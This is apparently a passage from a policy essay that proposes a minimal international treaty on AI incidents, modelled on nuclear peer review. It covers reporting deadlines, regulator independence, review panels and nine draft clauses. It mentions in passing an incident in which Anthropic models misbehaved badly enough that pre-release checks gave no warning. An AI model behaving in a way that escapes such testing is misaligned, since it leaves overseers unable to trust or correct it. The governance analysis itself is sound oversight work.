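When AISI published its October report, it had already tested two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A 2029 review meeting that examined the July 2026 incident would discuss a model that few people still used. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, made the mistake of not revisiting that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

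The timetable is fairly easy to change. The Convention allows at most three years between review meetings, and an AI treaty could require annual reports from the few countries with leading developers. The nuclear reviews are cheap, so money should not be a serious obstacle, though finding enough experts might be.

Urgent lessons should not wait for a meeting. A restricted database like the IRS could circulate them within days, and a standing technical group could meet every month to compare incidents and warn developers. Some of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed provide for frequent technical decisions. One would have the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the computing threshold, and other researchers argue for revising such thresholds every couple of months.

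A slower review would still be useful for things that change slowly, such as a regulator's legal powers, budget and independence from developers. Asking Sweden about its missing skills strategy every year, for example, would have become repetitive. Reviewers would need to direct their findings at practices that outlast any one model, such as monitoring tests as they happen, because a recommendation to retrain Mythos 5 would no longer be useful after three years.

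### Reviewers without developers of their own

Most parties to the nuclear convention have no nuclear power plants. The imbalance would be much greater under an AI treaty, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Peer review relies on the opinion of equals, and officials in Washington or Beijing may not care much what a country with no AI developers thinks of their rules. Many reviewers would also lack the experience to ask good questions, which is already a problem in the nuclear review.

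But a country without an AI developer can still have plenty of AI incidents to report, because its people and companies use foreign models, while a country without a reactor has no reactor incidents of its own. Its AI regulator may even hear about a failure before the developer does. Such countries would contribute evidence as well as judge others, so they have a better claim to take part than countries without plants have in the nuclear review.

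They can also build expertise without training large models. AISI's tests exposed serious problems in an American company's model, and Anthropic acknowledged after its own incidents that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A few such institutes, perhaps shared by neighbouring countries, could write much better questions than a hundred ministries working alone.

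Drawing lots to divide countries into seven groups, as in the nuclear method, would leave most groups without a major AI developer. All parties could instead review the developer countries together, with a panel of technical experts preparing the questions. The United States and China would then examine each other every year. They could be lenient with each other or quarrel over politics, so experts from other countries should draft the findings.

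### What reviewers would measure a country against

Nuclear reviewers can check a country against the Convention's articles and decades of IAEA standards. AI has no equivalent, and existing laws define an incident differently. Tests of models are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

Reviewers under a treaty on AI incidents could examine how a country finds out about failures and what it does next, so the treaty does not need to settle what makes a model safe. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has criteria that could serve as a start. They cover whether a jurisdiction has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, coverage of near misses, formal arrangements for sharing information, and published records of particular incidents it has received or handled since 2024.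 A reviewer could check most of these from public documents.

A country could meet every item on such a list and still have a timid regulator, much as Japan did before Fukushima. An AI treaty should therefore state plainly that the regulator cannot belong to a ministry that promotes the AI industry. Some governments would dislike that rule, but it would be much easier to check than "effective separation".

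Ortega's definition of an incident would help with the technical side. If each developer has to write down why it believes a model is safe, reviewers can ask which events contradicted those claims, even without a common test. But a developer could make its claims so vague that no event would contradict them. The regulator would have to reject vague claims before the model is released, which again depends on its powers.

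### The clauses a minimal treaty would need

A treaty with sanctions or a power to pause development would be formally stronger, but the largest countries would be unlikely to join. After Fukushima, China, India and the United States rejected even compulsory reviews of nuclear plants. Wasil points out that the IAEA, which has inspectors, can report violations of weapons rules but cannot punish them, so enforcement depends on the major powers. The European Union does enforce its nuclear safety rules, but through a court its members had already accepted.

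A minimal treaty could keep the nuclear convention's reliance on peers while correcting some of its weaknesses:

1. It covers models trained with more than an agreed amount of computing, including during testing and internal use.
2. Each country where companies develop or test such models has a regulator that can demand reports and records, examine models and order corrections. The regulator does not promote AI or run the tests it oversees.
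3. Developers and testers report serious harm and listed near misses within three days, and explain the causes within 60. They also search their records for incidents they may have missed.
4. A regulator that learns of an incident tells the countries where the developer is based, where the model was running and where it did or could have done harm.
5. Regulators enter every listed event in a restricted database, without details that would help someone repeat an attack.
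6. No government uses another's report as grounds for sanctions. National regulators can still punish companies that conceal incidents.
7. Countries with leading developers report and answer written questions every year, and others every three years. The reviewers publish their findings, and the country under review can add a reply but cannot block them.
8. A standing technical group updates the computing threshold and the list of events without amending the treaty.
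9. The treaty takes effect once a set number of countries have ratified it, including most of those with leading developers.

The seventh clause departs furthest from the nuclear convention, under which a country can apparently block a finding about itself. If the United States or China rejected the clause, negotiators could fall back on findings by consensus, with a duty to record any disagreement. That would be weaker, but better than omitting the points on which reviewers could not agree.

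The second clause matters more and deserves the most effort in negotiations. A mild finding based on good information can still help a regulator or parliament at home, while a harsh one based on a company's press release probably won't. The clause would also be difficult for the United States to meet, because California and New York have acted before the federal government. The federal government could comply by giving a federal agency the necessary powers, or by designating state authorities and guaranteeing itself access to their reports.

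The last clause follows the nuclear convention, which also could not take effect without the countries that mattered most. If the United States and China both stayed out, other governments could still learn from each other's reports of failures in American and Chinese models used in their countries. But they would have no right to ask about incidents inside the laboratories where the most capable models first run.
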